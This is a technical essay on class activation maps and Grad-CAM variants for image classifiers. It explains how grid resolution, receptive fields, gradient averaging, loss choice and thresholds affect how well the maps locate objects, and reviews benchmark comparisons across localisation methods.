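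A smoothly interpolated map can still place a border inside a cell if the cells have suitable values. Suppose that each cell's value is the share of its area that the 96-pixel square fills, so that interior cells have the value 1, cells along the sides 0.5 and those at the corners 0.25. After interpolation, a threshold of 0.5 puts the middle of each side on the true border but rounds off the corners, giving an IoU of 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.2, the value that Zhou and colleagues used, enlarges the rounded shape, moving the middle of each side about 19 pixels outwards and reducing the IoU to 0.60.

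On the same assumption, the cells along the leg have a value of about 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 removes them. At 0.2, they produce a stripe about 23 pixels wide along the middle of the column, wherever in the column the leg stands. If the leg straddles two columns, with 5 pixels in each, the cells have a value of only 0.16, and most of the leg disappears even at a threshold of 0.2.

A real class activation map adds up evidence for the class rather than measuring how full each cell is, so a cell that contains a paw might be the brightest of all. The map would then make the leg look too wide. At a threshold of 0.2, a single cell with the value 1, surrounded by zeros, becomes a blob about 51 pixels wide, five times the width of the leg.

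Grad-CAM's ReLU also affects where the border falls. If a cell with the value 1 is next to one with the value −1 on a grid of 32-pixel cells, the interpolated map without the ReLU falls to 15% of its maximum about 14 pixels from the bright cell's centre. With the ReLU, the neighbour becomes 0 and the distance grows to 27 pixels. This may explain part of the large change in localisation error when Selvaraju and colleagues removed the ReLU.

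Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a segmentation network, and in one picture the network missed the bicycles. They suggest that a map of 14 × 14 cells was too coarse to capture such thin shapes.

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and earlier layers have finer grids. But when Selvaraju and colleagues took maps from different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the earlier the layer was, the less well its map located a cat, because early layers respond to small local patterns that are weak evidence of the class. Later variants such as LayerCAM are designed to make better use of the earlier layers.

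### Receptive fields

So far, each cell has stood for its own square of the picture. In fact it responds to a larger region, its receptive field. When the layers form a single chain, Araujo and colleagues give the width of this region as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer l and the s values are the strides of the layers before it. A layer's filter widens the field more the later the layer comes. In VGG-16, a filter of width 3 adds 2 pixels in the first block of layers and 32 pixels in the last. The total is 212 pixels, so a cell that stands for a 32-pixel square on the map can respond to almost the whole width of the picture. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel picture.

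Pixels near the middle of a receptive field influence the cell more than pixels near the edge. With two layers of filters of width 3, the field is five pixels wide, and the middle pixel has three paths to the cell, its neighbours have two each, and the outermost pixels have one each. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within the field approaches a Gaussian shape, or bell curve, in deep networks, and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the full one.

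The evidence for a cell's value tends to lie near the cell's centre, but some of it can come from well outside the cell's square. A cell over grass may respond to the dog standing next to it, and the map then highlights the grass. Even if every cell's value is correct, the map shows only where the evidence is represented on the network's grid, which can differ from where it is in the picture.

The cells of a feature map can respond to a much larger area of the picture than their squares cover. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells. They permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower nine rows of cells to the class scores, so only the top five rows could affect the prediction. The squares of those five rows cover the top 80 rows of pixels, but the cells respond to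 the top 170. Only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, had no influence on the prediction. The network still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version.

If this network recognises a dog from its paws at row 150, a class activation map that correctly shows which cells count toward the class score cannot highlight the paws, because all of those cells are far above that row.

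### What averaging the gradients removes

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map and uses the result to weight every cell in that map. This is justified when the network applies global average pooling to the feature maps, because the gradient is then the same at every cell. Other networks can weight each position differently, and averaging discards those differences.

Take one feature map with two cells and the score 2A₁ − A₂. If both cells have the value 1, the score is 1. The gradients are 2 and −1, and their average is 0.5:

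| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient × value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM (own gradient × value) | 2 | −1 |

Grad-CAM gives both cells the same value, although cell 2 lowers the class score. If A₂ rises to 1.5, the score drops to 0.5 and the Grad-CAM values become 0.5 and 0.75, so cell 2 is now the brighter of the two.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

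HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

If a single linear layer follows the last feature maps, these gradients are the layer's weights. The cells of the HiResCAM map then add up to the class score, apart from the layer's constant, as in the example, where 2 − 1 = 1. Draelos and Carin base their guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only locations the network used on this property. The guarantee does not cover earlier layers or networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as the standard VGG-16.

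In networks with global average pooling followed by one linear layer, the three methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer once the maps are rescaled and passed through the same ReLU. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. At the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients therefore loses no information, and switching to HiResCAM would not change the map.

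Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed the effect on a network for which the methods give different results. They made two sets of 100 pictures, each with two animals of the same class, one in the part of the picture that could affect the network's output and one mostly in the strip at the bottom that could not. They then took the square root of the sum of squared map values inside the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. An even map would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored about 22% on both sets, and five other methods that give each feature map a single weight scored between 19% and 33%. A sixth, EigenCAM, scored over 50%. HiResCAM scored 0%, because the gradient is zero at every disconnected cell.

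The lower animal excites the same filters as the upper one. Grad-CAM computes a single weight for each feature map from all positions and applies it to the lower cells too, although the network does not use those cells. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM is positive on average in the invisible part of the picture if that part is not black. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a positive average is to be expected with random weights. The weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU keeps only the positive values.

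In this network, HiResCAM's enlarged map is blank from row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture is invisible to the network. Pixels in the 82 rows between can change the prediction, but the map never highlights them. HiResCAM's guarantee that it marks only locations the network used therefore applies to cells rather than pixels, because a cell's receptive field extends beyond the area the cell covers in the enlarged map.

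Averaging also changes the shape of the highlighted region. Draelos and Carin trained a ResNet-34 without global average pooling on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines for 20 classes. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from this network, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with HiResCAM, and collected five answers to each question about a pair. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM region to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM region bigger and 14% the HiResCAM region. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM region bigger and 68% the HiResCAM region.

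Grad-CAM's larger regions matched the outlines slightly better than HiResCAM's. The mean IoU was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet, using the best threshold for each method, class and network. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM spreads beyond the places the network used and happens to cover more of the object, in which case its higher IoU comes from an error in the explanation.

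### Patch grids in vision transformers

A standard vision transformer keeps one set of features per patch through all its layers, so its grid has one cell per patch. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel picture has a 14 × 14 grid, with four times as many cells as the last layer of a typical convolutional network. Some designs merge patches between layers. Swin, for example, usually ends with a 7 × 7 grid.

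The limits for the square are the same as for a convolutional network with 16-pixel cells. The 10-pixel leg fills 63% of a patch if it lies within one column of patches, and 31% of each patch if it straddles two columns evenly. A map with one value per patch cannot show where in the patch the leg is.

In a convolutional network, the receptive field of each cell of the map grows layer by layer around that cell. In a standard vision transformer, attention lets each patch draw on every other patch from the first layer on, so its receptive field is the whole picture. Skip connections carry a patch's own features forward, but the evidence in a patch need not come from nearby. The derivation of CAM may also fail, because many transformers compute the class score from an extra class token instead of an average over the patches.

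Work on segmentation shows the limits of enlarging such a grid. In *AnchorUp*, Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026) enlarge features from a coarse patch grid to cover every pixel. They observe that plain bilinear interpolation already reproduces the smooth regions of the detailed features, and that the missing parts are mostly edges and fine detail. The model in *Falcon Perception* (2026) uses 16-pixel patches and produces object masks. When its developers enlarged the features 16 times by bilinear interpolation, the masks had holes inside the objects and stray marks outside them.

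Both cases involve features rather than class activation maps, but the enlargement step is the same. *JAFAR* (2025) adds that the feature maps of vision encoders are often misaligned with the picture and contain artefacts tied to position. Its upsampling method therefore lets each pixel use a wide area of the grid instead of only the nearest patches.

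## Why does the highlighted region miss parts of the object or spill past it?

Some errors in class activation maps would remain even if the grid had a cell for every pixel. A map may mark a bird's head and leave out its body, or mark a train together with the rails beneath it. Both errors arise because the training labels indicate what a picture contains but not where it is. A network can predict the correct label from a few strongly activated cells, and it can also use anything that tends to appear alongside the object.

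### When one part is enough

With global average pooling, the class score is the average of the map's cells. Suppose a dog covers 14 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 map. If the cell on its head has the value 98 and all the others have 0, the score is 2. If all 14 cells have the value 7 and the background has 0, the score is also 2. The training loss depends only on the scores, so it does not favor the map that covers the dog. A threshold at 20% of the maximum marks only the head cell in the first map but the whole dog in the second. *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Sun, Zhang and Barnes, 2021) also notes that the loss requires only a high enough average.

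Averaging can also make a small part look more important than a large one, because a cell's brightness shows how much that cell contributes to the score, not how much the whole part contributes. Suppose one feature map responds to the dog's head and has the value 10 in 2 of 100 cells, while another responds to fur and has the value 10 in 20 cells. Their averages are 0.2 and 2. If the class weights are 10 and 1, each feature map adds 2 to the score. But the class activation map has the value 100 on the head and 10 on the fur, so a threshold at 20% of the maximum removes the fur, which supplied half the score.

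Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, describe this tendency for small active regions to get large weights, following earlier work by Bae, Noh and Kim. They also note that if a feature map with a negative weight is active on the body, the weighted sum subtracts it, making the body even darker.

How strongly a part is weighted depends on the other classes. A sheep's legs resemble those of other farm animals, so its head identifies it better. In *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well*, Chen and Sun (2023) show a picture of a bus where the "bus" map leaves out the upper and front parts. The "car" map highlights the upper part, and the "train" map highlights the front. They conclude that the classifier disregards regions it might confuse with another class. A few example pictures can't establish how common this is, but they show that the network may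 respond strongly to a missing region under a different label.

### Average pooling and max pooling

Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling reduces the bias towards a single part because training should encourage the network to find all the discriminative parts. Global max pooling represents each feature map by its largest value, so lower values elsewhere in that map don't affect the score. With average pooling, every additional part the network recognises raises the score and every low value lowers it.

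*Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) hypothesizes that max pooling produces maps that point to the discriminative part, because it sends gradients to only one cell. It expects average pooling, which spreads gradients over all cells, to produce maps that cover the full body plus some nearby or correlated background.

Zhou and colleagues tested their argument by training GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. With five guesses per picture, the localisation error was 43.0% for average pooling and 45.3% for max pooling. Part of this gap comes from misclassification, because a wrong label counts as a localisation error and the classification error was also 0.7 points higher with max pooling. The argument covers only parts that provide evidence for the class. Responding to a leg that does not help to identify the animal would not improve the network's classification.

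Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) report in *Seed, Expand and Constrain* that max pooling makes objects come out too small, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but average pooling makes them come out too large. The average pooling result seems to conflict with class activation maps that show only a head, but the networks average different things. Kolesnikov and Lampert's segmentation networks output a probability for each location, and a probability can't exceed 1. If an object fills 10 of 100 locations and the network marks them perfectly, the average is only 0.1, and the loss term for this class is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. That term falls to zero only if the network marks the entire picture. The cells of a class activation map have no such upper limit, so one very high value can make up for many low ones.

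Kolesnikov and Lampert's compromise ranks the locations from highest to lowest score and gives each a slightly smaller weight than the one before. For classes present in the picture, they chose the weights so that the top 10% of locations carry half the total weight. This amounts to an assumption about how large objects usually are, because the image labels alone do not provide their size.

### Weak activation and the threshold

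Parts of an object that look dark on the map may still have positive values. When Sun and colleagues kept every location with a value above zero in the class activation maps for the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images, those locations covered 84% of the object pixels. This figure does not measure spill, since marking the whole image would cover 100%. Sun and colleagues call the activation over-complete and uneven. But the figure does show that an ordinary classifier responds to most of the object, although much of the response is too weak to stand out.

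Whether a part seems to be missing can depend on the threshold. In an invented example from Chen and Sun, a bird's head has the value 130 and its tail 35. Dividing both by the maximum, 130, gives 1.00 and 0.27, so a threshold of 0.2 includes the tail and a threshold of 0.3 excludes it. Someone who knew the outline could choose the better threshold for each picture, but researchers normally use one threshold for all pictures. Lowering it to recover the tail in one picture may add background in another.

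The same dependence can make one method seem to cover more than another. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, show a duck whose class activation map peaks on the face. With two methods designed to widen the map, the high values spread over the body. But when Choe and colleagues gave each map its own best threshold, the IoU values differed much less than the maps' appearance suggests.

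Sun and colleagues also argue that a strong response to one part of an object can suppress a weaker response to another part. Convolutional layers have negative weights, so a strong response to a sheep's head could lower the response to its body in a later layer. The researchers cut pictures into four pieces around the centre of the highlighted region and ran the unchanged classifier on each piece. In a picture of a sheep, the pieces without the head now had highlights on other parts of the animal.

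This fits their argument but doesn't prove it. If each piece's map is rescaled to its own maximum, removing the head will make the body look brighter even if the body's raw values stay the same. Sun and colleagues did not try to trace the suppression back through a deep network, which they say would be difficult.

### Context that comes with the class

Most photographs of trains also show rails. A network that learns from the label "train" can use the rails as evidence, and the label doesn't distinguish them from the train. Chen and Sun give rails as an example of background that class activation maps wrongly include. *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports similar spill onto the woods around birds and the ocean around ships.

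More pictures of the same class may not stop the highlighted region from spilling onto the background. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *MinMaxCAM*, tried to remove the background by training the map to keep what several pictures of a class have in common. Their method failed on the brown creeper because the pictures of this bird throughout the data set also have tree trunks in common.

If the map highlights the tree trunk instead of the bird, it is wrong about where the bird is, but it may still correctly show which part of the image led the classifier to its label. We can't tell from the map alone whether the classifier used the trunk, because a cell over the bark may have the bird in its receptive field and be responding to the bird.

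Yang and colleagues also examined the map for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. It tended to highlight the background and leave the object dark. They explain that a class gets a low probability when its weights for the object's distinctive features are low. Rescaling may also contribute, because background cells near zero become the brightest on the map if the object's cells are strongly negative. In either case, a bright background on such a map is poor evidence that the background supports the class.

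### Exact probabilities and an inexact outline

Training on more pictures or with a better network may not solve the problem of context. Choe and colleagues treat a picture as a collection of patches, each showing one cue, such as a duck's head or water. They assume that the map gives the exact probability of the class for each cue, and prove that even then a threshold may fail to separate the object from the background.

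Their lemma is that a perfect threshold exists if and only if every object cue predicts the class at least as well as every background cue, apart from cases with zero probability. If the condition holds, a threshold between the highest background probability and the lowest object probability separates the two groups. Conversely, if a threshold separates them, every object cue must lie above it and every background cue below it. The lemma assumes continuously distributed probabilities, so exact ties, which would be an exception, are negligible.

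The following invented picture of a duck breaks the condition:

| Cue | Area | Probability of "duck" | Part of the duck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Body | 40 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Feet | 5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Water | 100 | 0.5 | No |

The feet have a low probability because they look much like those of other birds, and the water has a higher one because many training pictures with water show ducks. The duck's total area is 55.

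| Threshold | Highlighted region | Overlap ÷ combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Head | 10 ÷ 55 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | Head and body | 50 ÷ 55 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | Head, body, feet and water | 55 ÷ 155 | 0.35 |

Although all its probabilities are exact, the same map misses most of the duck at one threshold and spreads across the picture at another. Every threshold that includes the duck's feet also includes the water.

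The lemma rules out a perfect match but not a good one, such as an IoU of 0.91. How much the wrong order lowers the best IoU depends on the areas involved. If the body's probability were 0.45 instead of 0.7, the water would come before the body as well, and the best IoU at any threshold would drop to 0.35.

Choe and colleagues conclude that no weakly supervised method can make a correct prediction in such a case. That conclusion is broader than the lemma, which covers only methods that threshold each patch's class probability, or any other score that ranks the patches in the same order. A method that also used colour boundaries, or assumed that objects are connected, might add the feet without the water. Class activation maps also only approximate the assumed probabilities. Training fits the average patch score to the whole picture's label, and each patch's score is then divided by the largest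 to produce the map.

Real patches also overlap and can contain several cues. If the receptive field of a cell over the feet includes the body, that cell may have a higher class score than cells over distant water. But the receptive field of a cell over the water beside the duck can also include the body, so the boundary between the duck and the water may remain unclear.

The probabilities also depend on the training set, and Choe and colleagues suggest changing it. Suppose 100 of the 200 water patches in a training set come from duck pictures, which gives the probability of 0.5 in the table. Adding pictures with 300 more water patches but no ducks lowers that probability to 100/500, or 0.2. If the other probabilities stay the same, a threshold of 0.25 now recovers the duck exactly. Another option is to add duck pictures that show more of the feet.

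Choe and colleagues suspect a related problem in CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. Every picture contains a bird, so the networks use only parts of birds to make predictions. The researchers believe adding pictures without birds would improve the maps.

### How coverage differs between networks

Networks trained on the same pictures and labels can make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues compared VGG16 with MobileNetV2, a lightweight network, on the CUB birds and measured how much of each predicted box was background. Background made up more than 10% of the box in about half the pictures with MobileNetV2 and about a quarter with VGG16. Less background doesn't necessarily mean a better box, because a box around the head alone would contain very little. In their examples, VGG16 often highlighted only a small part of the object.

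Wang and colleagues then adjusted the class weights with two extra loss terms, one that enlarges the highlighted region and one that shrinks it. VGG16's boxes improved with more emphasis on the enlarging term, while MobileNetV2's improved with more emphasis on the shrinking term. This supports the view that VGG16's highlighted regions mostly miss parts of the object and MobileNetV2's mostly spill past it.

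The architecture may not be the only cause. A finer grid can come with more spill past the object. Wang and colleagues reduced the stride in some layers of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 to get finer grids, and found that the resulting maps can be bright over much of the background.

Yasuki and Taki studied three newer convolutional networks with large filters, also on CUB. In addition to the class activation maps, they used principal component analysis to find the main spatial pattern shared by each network's feature maps, without using the class weights. They drew a box from this pattern and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5.

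| Network | Filter width | Typical class activation map | Correct boxes from the main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 7 | Whole bird, somewhat too wide | 83.3% |
| RepLKNet | 31 | Whole bird, fairly close fit | 93.6% |
| SLaK | 51 or 61 | Part of the bird | 30.5% |

Yasuki and Taki attribute the difference to the feature maps. In ConvNeXt and RepLKNet, many feature maps respond to the whole bird, so the weighted sum can cover it even if some weights emphasise the head. Filter width does not explain the difference, since SLaK has the widest filters and the least complete class activation maps. The size of the area that effectively influences a cell doesn't explain it either, since it is generally smallest in ConvNeXt and largest in RepLKNet, with SLaK in between.

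They also checked whether feature maps with negative weights were darkening the body. In RepLKNet, these feature maps are mostly inactive. In ConvNeXt, they are active in much the same places as the positively weighted ones. Boxes drawn from ConvNeXt's negatively weighted maps alone were correct for 66.6% of the pictures, compared with 67.3% for the positively weighted maps. Subtracting one pattern from a similar one weakens the map without changing its shape much. SLaK's two figures were almost the same as ConvNeXt's, so negative weights probably don't explain its incomplete maps.

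Some of the difference between the architectures was already present before training, in the relation between the weights and the averages of the feature maps. But architecture alone does not determine coverage. Among six versions of RepLKNet that Yasuki and Taki fine-tuned without data augmentation, the share of correct boxes from class activation maps ranged from 56% to 85%. The versions differed in size, pretraining data and image resolution. Augmentation, which alters the training images, changed the share by −5.8 to +4.0 points.

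### What the softmax loss leaves undetermined

The class weights are partly arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the softmax output. Oh and Noh (2025) show in *Beyond Softmax* that increasing the weight of one feature map by the same amount for every class raises all the scores equally, but adds a multiple of that feature map to each class's activation map.

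The earlier CAM example has two feature maps, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0). Their weights are 3 and −1 for class A, and 0 and 2 for class B.

| Change for both classes | Weights for A | Map for A | Scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, −1 | 12, −2, −2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Add 3 to the second weight | 3, 2 | 12, 4, 4, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Subtract 4 from the first weight | −1, −1 | −4, −2, −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

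Each class has a probability of 50% in all three cases. But with a ReLU and a 20% threshold, the map for A marks one cell in the first case, three in the second and none in the third. The size of a contribution and even its sign can change while the classifier's predictions stay the same. Oh and Noh call these two distortions additive logit shift and sign collapse.

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two final layers that give identical probabilities for every picture. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation with each layer to grids of pictures from different classes. With one layer, 65.7% of the positive relevance fell on the picture of the right class, compared with 11.9% with the other.

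The softmax loss permits these examples, but training may produce less extreme ones. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to one feature map's weights add up to zero across the classes, so any shift common to all classes comes from the initial weights. Each class's weights are still learned relative to those of the other classes. A part that supports every class equally therefore gains no weight from training, while a part shared by only some classes can gain weight for those classes because it separates them from the rest.

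Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so adding the same amount to every score generally changes the loss. Suppose class A is present and class B is absent. Raising both scores from 2 to 5 leaves the softmax loss the same but increases the binary loss from about 2.3 to 5.0, because the network now gives B a higher probability. Gairola and colleagues trained final layers with each loss on top of the same frozen networks. The binary loss gave consistently better localisation across several kinds of pretraining and saliency methods. It also improved the results of pixel deletion tests, so the benefit went beyond localisation.

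Oh and Noh got less consistent results for localisation. They kept the original classifier for naming the object and trained a second final layer with a binary loss to draw the map. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures with a correct box when the true class is known:

| Network | CAM, original | CAM, binary | Grad-CAM, original | Grad-CAM, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 49.0 | 59.4 |
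| ResNet-50 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| InceptionV3 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 45.2 |

CAM's gains ranged from almost nothing to 2.4 points. Grad-CAM improved greatly on VGG-16 but got slightly worse on the other two networks. Oh and Noh's method also sets negative weights to zero before drawing the map, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the loss.

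## How closely do the maps match objects when measured?

Class activation maps usually match objects better than pixel-level gradient maps do, at least when the measure compares boxes or areas. But the scores are less impressive than they look, because benchmark photographs tend to show one large object near the middle. On three benchmarks, a blurred spot at the centre of every picture scored only 9 to 13 points lower than a class activation map. Training methods designed to make the maps cover more of the object barely improved the scores when researchers compared them on equal terms.

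### What the measures count

The usual localisation accuracy on ImageNet requires both the right label and a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a network can raise it just by classifying better. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe and colleagues avoided this by drawing each map for the correct class, whatever the network had predicted. They defined box accuracy as

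BoxAcc(τ, δ) = the share of pictures whose predicted box, drawn at threshold τ, has an IoU of at least δ with the true box

The predicted box surrounds the largest connected region above τ. MaxBoxAcc is the highest box accuracy that any single τ achieves across the test set, with δ fixed at 0.5. This avoids penalizing a method just because a conventional threshold such as 20% doesn't suit it. But finding the best τ requires true boxes, so MaxBoxAcc can overstate the accuracy a user without annotations would get. It also counts a box with an IoU of 0.51 as correct and one with an IoU of 0.49 as wrong.

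For pictures with masks, Choe and colleagues used pixel average precision (PxAP). Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map marks. As the threshold drops step by step, PxAP adds up

Σₗ Precision(τₗ) × (Recall(τₗ) − Recall(τₗ₋₁))

so each gain in recall counts in proportion to the precision at that step.

In the invented 4 × 4 map from the beginning, the six object cells have the values 12, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 2. Of the ten background cells, four have the value 3 and six have the value 2. At a threshold of 5, the map marks four object cells and no background, so the precision is 1 and the recall is 4/6. At 3, it marks nine cells, five of them on the object. At 2, it marks all 16 cells, six of them on the object. PxAP is therefore 4/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5/9 + 1/6 × 6/16, or 0.82.

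Two simpler measures need no threshold. The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of the map lies on the object. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on chest X-rays, calls the share of maps that pass this test the hit rate. The other measure is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the mask. The table compares the example map with one that keeps only the brightest cell and one in which every cell has the same value.

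| Measure | Example map | Brightest cell only | All cells equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit | No single brightest point |
| Share of total inside the mask | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| PxAP | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mask IoU at the best threshold | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The pointing game gives the first two maps the same score, and the share inside the mask is higher for the single-cell map, even though that map misses five-sixths of the object. Adding or subtracting a constant across the map also changes the share. For example, subtracting the minimum value of 2 from every cell raises it from 0.61 to 0.86.

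PxAP for a single picture depends only on how the cells rank by value, so normalisation does not change it. But Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of many pictures and apply the same thresholds to all of them, so normalisation does affect their scores, and pictures with large objects carry more weight.

### Area and contour

None of these measures directly compares the contours. Suppose the object is a square 100 pixels wide and the map marks a square 96 pixels wide with the same centre. The IoU is 96²/100², or 0.92, although the outlines are two pixels apart and share no pixels.

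A boundary measure compares the outlines instead. One common kind combines the share of the predicted outline that lies within a set distance, or tolerance, of the true outline with the share of the true outline that lies within that distance of the predicted one. The two squares score 0 with a tolerance of one pixel and 1 with a tolerance of three. The tolerance therefore has to suit the question, and a score is hard to interpret unless the tolerance is reported with it.

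The same two-pixel error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. A square 16 pixels wide, centered inside one 20 pixels wide, is off by two pixels on each side, and the IoU of the two squares is only 0.64.

A clean gradient map might mark only the rim of the 100-pixel square, two pixels deep. The rim covers 784 of the square's 10,000 pixels, so the mask IoU is 0.08. But the box around the rim is the same as the box around the object, so the box IoU is 1. A map that marks only outlines therefore scores higher on box measures than on mask measures, which matters when comparing gradient maps with class activation maps. The comparisons below score boxes, areas or points, so they measure how well each kind of map finds and covers an object, but not which kind follows its contour more closely.

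### Gradient maps against class activation maps

Zhou and colleagues compared their class activation maps with the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues on ImageNet. Both methods start from a class score. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the methods' localisation error with one guess per picture.

| Network | Error, CAM | Error, gradient | Good boxes if the label is right, CAM | Good boxes if the label is right, gradient |
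|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 61.3% | 67% | 57% |
| VGGnet | 57.2% | 61.1% | 64% | 57% |
| AlexNet | 67.2% | 65.2% | 67% | 61% |

CAM had a lower localisation error than the gradient maps on two networks but a higher one on AlexNet. However, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of each network to compute CAM, which raised AlexNet's classification error from 42.6% to 51.1%. The last two columns show localisation accuracy divided by classification accuracy, which removes most of this effect, assuming that the gradient maps came from the original networks. By this measure, CAM scores 6 to 10 points higher on all three networks, though the two sets of correctly labelled pictures differ slightly.

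The two groups also drew their boxes differently. Zhou and colleagues used a plain threshold. Simonyan and colleagues took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's, then used a colour segmentation program to find the object. The gradient results therefore depend partly on the colours of the photograph.

On the competition's test set, with five guesses per picture, the gradient method had an error of 46.4% and CAM 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced CAM's error to 37.1% by submitting both tight and loose boxes for the most likely classes. A GoogLeNet trained with true boxes had an error of 26.7%.

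Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, compared the methods more evenly, using the same network, score and measure for each. The network was a ResNet-50 trained without class labels, using MoCo v2. It had learned to match altered versions of the same picture and to tell them from other pictures. The score measured how well the network matched a picture to itself rather than to others in a batch. Each gradient method averaged ten gradients per picture.

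They used MaxBoxAccV2, a later version of MaxBoxAcc that averages the box accuracy at IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also scores a box around every connected region and keeps the best match, so a second bright patch no longer lowers the score. Its values cannot be compared with MaxBoxAcc values.

| Method (MaxBoxAccV2) | ImageNet | CUB birds | Flowers | PASCAL VOC | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
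| Integrated gradients | 48.4 | 35.4 | 70.7 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 51.7 | 51.5 | 72.8 | 57.3 | 48.7 |
| Class activation map | 55.9 | 64.1 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 49.9 |

The class activation map scored highest on every dataset, but its lead over the better gradient method ranged from 12.6 points on the bird dataset to 0.4 on OpenImages. Choe and colleagues report that a centred blob, drawn without looking at the image, scores 48.9 on this measure on ImageNet, so integrated gradients located objects there no better than the blob did.

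Part of the class activation map's lead may come from an extra step. Mo and colleagues removed feature maps with negative weights before adding up the rest to make the class activation map, and they say the gradient methods have no simple equivalent. In a separate test on CUB with a smaller network, leaving out this step lowered the map's mask IoU from 0.46 to 0.29.

Their network also located ImageNet objects about as well as an ordinary classifier's class activation map, scoring 55.9 against 56.0. A map can therefore match objects well even when the network has not been trained to name them. This makes a good match weak evidence about how a classifier reached its label.

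### Testing the methods that widen the map

Much of the research after CAM tried to stop the maps from concentrating on one part of the object. Choe and colleagues re-evaluated five of the resulting training methods:

- Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides randomly chosen squares of a grid laid over each training picture.
- ACoL adds a second classifier, which has to name the object after the first classifier's brightest region has gone from the features.
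- ADL blanks the most active region of the feature maps in some training steps and emphasises it in others.
- SPG turns the network's own activations into rough masks of object and background and uses them as extra training targets.
- CutMix pastes patches from one training picture into another and mixes their labels to match.

The best published localisation accuracy had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this gain came from tuning. Some researchers had chosen their thresholds by looking at example results, and others had compared settings on the test pictures. Both practices amount to using information about object locations, which weakly supervised methods are supposed to do without.

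Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of annotated pictures for choosing its settings and kept the test pictures separate. They used three data sets: ImageNet, the CUB birds, and 100 classes from OpenImages, which has object masks and which earlier methods had not used as a benchmark. For each combination of method, data set and network (VGG, Inception or ResNet), they trained on image labels with 30 random settings and kept the best one. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

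They added two baselines: a round, blurred spot in the centre of every picture, and a network trained directly on the annotated pictures to mark the object's pixels. The table shows averages over the three networks and gives the later methods' results as changes from CAM.

| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAcc) | CUB (MaxBoxAcc) | OpenImages (PxAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| HaS | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 |
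| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
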